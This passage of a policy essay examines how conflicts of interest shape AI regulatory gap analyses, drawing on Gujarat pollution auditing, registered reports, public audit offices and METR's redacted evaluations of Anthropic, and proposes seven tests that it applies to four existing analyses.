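Pollution is easier to check than whether a document covers a risk. Two honest people who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two honest coders can disagree about whether a vague sentence covers loss of control. If a second team repeats the coding and the first is paid to match it, the first team might only learn the second team's habits. Repeat coding can catch careless or dishonest work, but it can't establish which coding rule is right.

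A bigger difference is that the rules in Gujarat had already settled what auditors measured and how much pollution was too much, so the auditors controlled little except the readings. In AI gap analyses, the scope, taxonomy and benchmark explain many of the differences between findings, and choosing the analyst at random won't help if the commissioner sets all three in the contract.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. If a factory can still choose its auditor, the auditor still benefits from a reputation for leniency, even with repeat measurements, and a higher fee does little if nobody checks the work. A commissioner who copied only the cheapest part shouldn't expect an 80 percent improvement. Even all four changes probably wouldn't have as large an effect on gap analyses,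 because inventing a pollution reading is a much cruder fault than choosing a convenient list of laws.

### Settling the method first

Some scientific journals offer registered reports, which set the method before anyone knows the result. The journal reviews the question and the planned analysis before the researchers collect their data. If it accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the study whatever the outcome.

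*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 44 percent of the registered reports and 96 percent of the ordinary papers. The difference is large, but some of it probably comes from which hypotheses researchers tested, since they chose which format to use and many of the registered reports repeated earlier studies.

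An independent board could approve a gap analysis's scope, taxonomy, coding rule and benchmark before coding begins. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that a company can get around this kind of safeguard by trying several designs in private and then publicly declaring the one it liked best. This would be even easier with a gap analysis because the documents already exist. A commissioner could have a language model code a whole archive under a dozen rules, pick one, and register it as if no coding had been done.

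One way to avoid this is to let the board choose the design. Another is to apply the registered design to documents that don't exist yet, such as the bills legislators introduce the following year. The second option is slow, and it works only for counts and coding studies, because a legal review has to deal with the law as it stands.

Cochrane, which publishes medical reviews, doesn't accept money for them from companies with a commercial interest in the result. Since 2020 it has also required the first author, the last author and at least two-thirds of the whole team to be free of relevant financial conflicts.

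Those rules would keep an app developers' group from paying for a review of app law. They would do much less about a charity's commitment to a cause, since Cochrane asks authors to declare non-financial interests but doesn't exclude people for them by default. A stricter rule would be hard to apply to AI, where most experts have already said publicly what they think governments should do.

### Public audit offices

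The law limits what the people under examination can do to a public auditor, a protection that a private commissioner can't give its contractor. Australia's Auditor-General serves a single ten-year term, and no minister can order an audit to start, stop or change direction. The head of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, serves a single 15-year term.

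In 2025 the Australian National Audit Office reported on how the country's tax office governs its use of AI. It found that 74 percent of the tax office's 43 AI models in production (about 32) had no completed data ethics assessment. These assessments were part of the tax office's own ethics process, so the auditors didn't have to invent a benchmark or ask experts how much ethical review would be enough. By law, the tax office also had 28 days to comment on the draft, and the Auditor-General had to include its comments in the final report.

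The GAO worked in a similar way in December 2023, when it compared 23 federal agencies' handling of AI with requirements in statutes and executive orders. Twenty agencies reported about 1,200 current or planned uses of AI, and the lists from 15 of them had incomplete or inaccurate entries. The GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies.

Both audits mainly tested whether agencies had followed existing rules, rather than whether those rules were enough. The Australian office doesn't judge the merits of government policy, so it could report the missing ethics assessments but couldn't say whether the government should have kept its mandatory guardrails. Judging agencies against their own promises also favors those that promise little, because a tax office with no ethics process would have had no missing assessments.

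The GAO has more freedom because it can suggest that Congress consider a new law. But Congress requests or mandates most of its work, so members' interests still influence which topics it studies. Neither office has a general power to inspect private companies' AI models, and both depend on politicians for their budgets.

Any commissioner could adopt the right of reply with little effort. Hung and colleagues, for example, could have sent their result on finance to the banking regulators and asked which general laws the archive had left out.

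### A report that governments sponsor but don't write

The International AI Safety Report separates its sponsors from its authors. Governments commissioned it at the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, led the 96 experts who wrote it (Bommasani, 2025, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*). Thirty countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN nominated members of its advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content, so governments couldn't delete findings.

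Having many sponsors probably helps too, because they don't all want the same policy. But the sponsors still chose the subject, and a report on the safety of advanced AI was bound to cover its dangers more than its benefits. Bengio is also a prominent voice on those dangers. The report's sources don't have to be peer reviewed, and its authors judge their quality, so the choice of authors matters more.

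The report collects evidence and doesn't recommend policies. This makes it easier to keep sponsors from influencing the conclusions, but it also means the authors never have to decide how much regulation would be enough, which anyone writing a gap analysis has to do.

Bommasani describes another model, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments help set its scope and nominate experts, but a bureau of experts selects the authors, aiming for a balance of regions, institutions and disciplines. Authors discuss disagreements at length instead of voting on them. Where they can't agree, they express their uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical probabilities, and they can record their dissent.

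Standard terms would be useful in legal gap analyses such as the App Association's map, which counts untested laws as coverage. A scale from "settled" through "arguable" to "no known law" would show readers how much of the coverage depends on future judgments.

Bommasani wants NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, to organise scientific consensus on AI policy in this way. Bommasani acknowledges that NeurIPS has its own conflict of interest, because it depends extensively on funding from the AI industry, but thinks the conference could manage this as it manages conflicts in peer review. That would be harder than keeping a reviewer away from a colleague's paper, because the whole conference would have to be kept independent of its main funders.

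### Evaluators inside AI companies

Six AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The agreement carries out the voluntary White House accord they signed in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so companies may choose their auditors before the standards exist. If each company also pays the auditor it chooses, the arrangement will closely resemble Gujarat's old one.

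Anthropic has already given the non-profit evaluator METR the kind of access an employee would have. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish some safety-relevant information because it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. Its criteria for evaluators include expertise, independence and holding no equity in the company.

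METR relies mainly on donations. It has not taken money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses a significant amount of free access to the companies' models. Its need for that access gives it a reason to be lenient. We can't assume this is cancelled out by the reason it has to be alarmed, which comes from its mission to help the world avoid "catastrophic mistakes" with AI.

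In November 2026 METR published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. The work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster.

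The redactions are less harmful because METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether a finding depended on it. METR also published a table describing the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know where they have to trust METR, but they still can't check the main conclusion.

METR showed how much its choice of methods affected its result. Its main measure of progress, which uses benchmark scores, gave a rate 1.9 times the earlier one. Other defensible methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Outsiders can see from this range that the finding of some acceleration is firmer than the estimate that the rate roughly doubled, but they can't try methods that METR didn't think of.

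The access produced information that the public would not otherwise have had. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The public version described the acceleration from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also said it was plausible that the company had exceeded two overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public wording was a defensible summary, but it hid how close the estimate was to two.

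METR has also criticised its host, Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These criticisms are better evidence of independence than a written policy, because METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. Its agreement that the risk was low deserves a little more caution for the same reason.

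A company that controls a reviewer's access can also limit what the review covers. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had started the work but had not reached any conclusion on that point. A company can do this when it has invited the reviewer, whereas a tax office can't do it to an auditor with legal powers.

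The small size of the field also makes independence harder to achieve. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Choosing evaluators at random, as in Gujarat, would be difficult when so few people are qualified.

| Arrangement | Who selects the examiner | Who pays | Who grants access | Who controls publication |
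|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The factory | The factory | The factory, under a legal duty | The auditor reports to the factory and the regulator |
| Gujarat, new rules | Researchers, by lot | A central fund | The factory, under a legal duty | The same, with repeat measurements |
| Australian audit office | The Auditor-General | Parliament's budget | The law | The Auditor-General, with the audited body's reply |
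| International AI Safety Report | The chair, with an advisory panel that governments nominate | Governments | Mostly not needed, since the evidence is public | The authors |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors, with free model access from AI companies | Anthropic | METR, subject to Anthropic's redactions |

For a May 2026 report covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR let each company decide which non-public evidence could be disclosed but gave none of them editorial control.

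In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" because companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. No settled method exists for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An independent auditor of loss of control would therefore have to develop a benchmark first, unlike the Australian auditors, who could count missing ethics assessments because everyone knew what a completed one was.

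### Seven tests

A single organisation can meet seven tests that make its gap analysis easier to trust, even though it can't create a common fund or give its contractor legal protection. The evidence is stronger for some of these tests than for others.

The easiest safeguard is to disclose who paid for the analysis and which policies the commissioner and the analysts already supported. This keeps readers from mistaking an advocate for a neutral party, and the sponsor effects in medicine and education show why this matters. But disclosure doesn't change the analysis itself. In Gujarat, auditors filed false reports even though it was common knowledge that the factories they audited paid them.

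Fixing the scope, coding rule and benchmark in advance stops an analyst from trying several versions and keeping the most striking one. Registered reports provide the best evidence for this test, though their authors chose the format. The main drawback is rigidity, since coders often discover halfway through that a category makes no sense. They should be free to change it if they publish both the old and the new results.

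A commissioner should also use a taxonomy written by someone else. Otherwise it can influence the findings by listing risks that existing law handles well, or ones the law handles badly. The closest evidence comes from education, where effects were about twice as large on tests the experimenters had made themselves. However, a borrowed list may fit the question poorly, and it reflects its author's priorities. A commissioner can also choose whichever list is convenient, so using two lists from authors who disagree would be safer.

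The evidence for putting critics on the panel is weaker. Experiments have found that researchers rate a study more highly when they like its conclusion, so a panel that agrees on policy may overlook a flaw that an opponent would notice. This is a reason to expect critics to help, but the experiments didn't measure how much. Critics are most useful before the coding starts, when a trade association's lawyer and an AI safety researcher could argue about what counts as coverage. Including them will slow the process, and one member could block it unless the panel can publish a dissent and move on.

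Open data lets outsiders find mistakes that the analysts missed. The appendix to the federal study swaps the definitions of fraud and cyberattacks. The counts match those in the main text, so this is probably a printing error, and readers can check because the study lists every category with its counts. Publishing data takes staff time, and some evidence has to stay private. When analysts withhold evidence, they can follow METR and say what kind is missing and which findings depend on it.

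The re-coding test repeats the analysis with other defensible choices. Two scopes, two taxonomies and three coding rules would give twelve versions. Someone other than the original analyst should choose these scopes, taxonomies and rules. The strongest reason for this test is that 71 research teams using the same immigration data got different results.

The percentage of versions in which a gap survives can mislead because nobody knows which versions deserve the most weight, so it is more useful to report which choice reverses the finding. In the invented country with ten documents, discrimination was the bigger gap only when the analyst counted mentions in AI-specific documents, so a reader who thinks general law and binding duties matter can ignore that version. Language models have made it easy to repeat the coding, but adding general law still takes a lot of work, and that version is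 often the one most worth running.

Finally, the commissioner should promise at the start to publish the result even if it finds no gap. Suppose 20 groups each study a different risk, and half of them find a gap. If all ten of those groups publish but only three of the others do, readers will see gaps in 10 of 13 studies (77 percent) when the true figure is 50 percent. An industry group has a reason to hide gaps instead, so it should promise to publish even if it finds one. Evidence that people bury unwelcome results is fairly good. Developers of school programmes appear to do it, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite asbestos and oil companies that kept quiet about harms their own research had found. A public register of planned analyses would help readers notice when a report is missing. The commissioner may end up paying for a study that helps its opponents, and some commissioners would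 rather not start one on those terms.

### Four analyses against the tests

| Test | AI Safety Index | MIT map | Australian expert survey | App Association map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding and positions disclosed | Policy aims stated openly | No funder named on the overview page | Policy aims stated openly | Policy aims stated openly; the press reported Apple's share and the group confirmed it |
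| Method fixed in advance | Partly: grading scales fixed, weights left to reviewers | Partly: tested in a pilot, scoring scale changed later | Partly: same questions for everyone, but no shared meaning of "inadequate" | Partly: outline published for comment, with the remedy already in it |
| Taxonomy from someone else | No, apart from SaferAI's indicators in one domain | No, the MIT team's own | No, the charity's five threats | No, the association's seven categories |
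| Critics on the panel | Some outside reviewers criticised the method, but several share the institute's concerns | Outside partners, but no declared critics | Unclear, because recruitment isn't explained | Public comments only |
| Open data | Evidence published, individual grades confidential | Documents public, and counts published for the federal study | Percentages published | Laws listed by name |
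| Re-coding test | None reported | Two reruns by Hung and colleagues, neither with general law | None reported | None reported |
| Duty to publish any result | None stated, but new editions appear regularly | None stated, but the team issues updates | None stated | None stated, though a full report is promised |

None of the four analyses took its whole list of risks from an outsider, and none has a stated duty to publish unwelcome results. The MIT map does best on open data and re-coding, but it may still be wrong about regulation because its data lacks the general laws that nobody collected. The App Association's map does poorly on several tests, but a lawyer can check any law on it in an afternoon.

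The table is more useful for finding the easiest improvement to each analysis than for ranking the four, because adding up its cells would produce another report card with its own coding rule and benchmark. The Future of Life Institute could publish its reviewers' grades without their names to show how far they disagreed, although with only seven reviewers some might still be identifiable. The MIT team could add banking law for one pair, fraud in finance, and see how much of the mismatch remains. Good Ancestors could explain how it found its 64 experts and also ask them about discrimination and privacy, to learn whether they call government measures inadequate on every subject.

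The App Association and Good Ancestors could also exchange lists. The association's lawyers would look for existing US laws that deal with the charity's five threats, and the charity would test the association's seven categories against Australian law. Each would then be using a list its opponent chose. Any gap the association admitted, or any area the charity found well covered, would be hard to dismiss.
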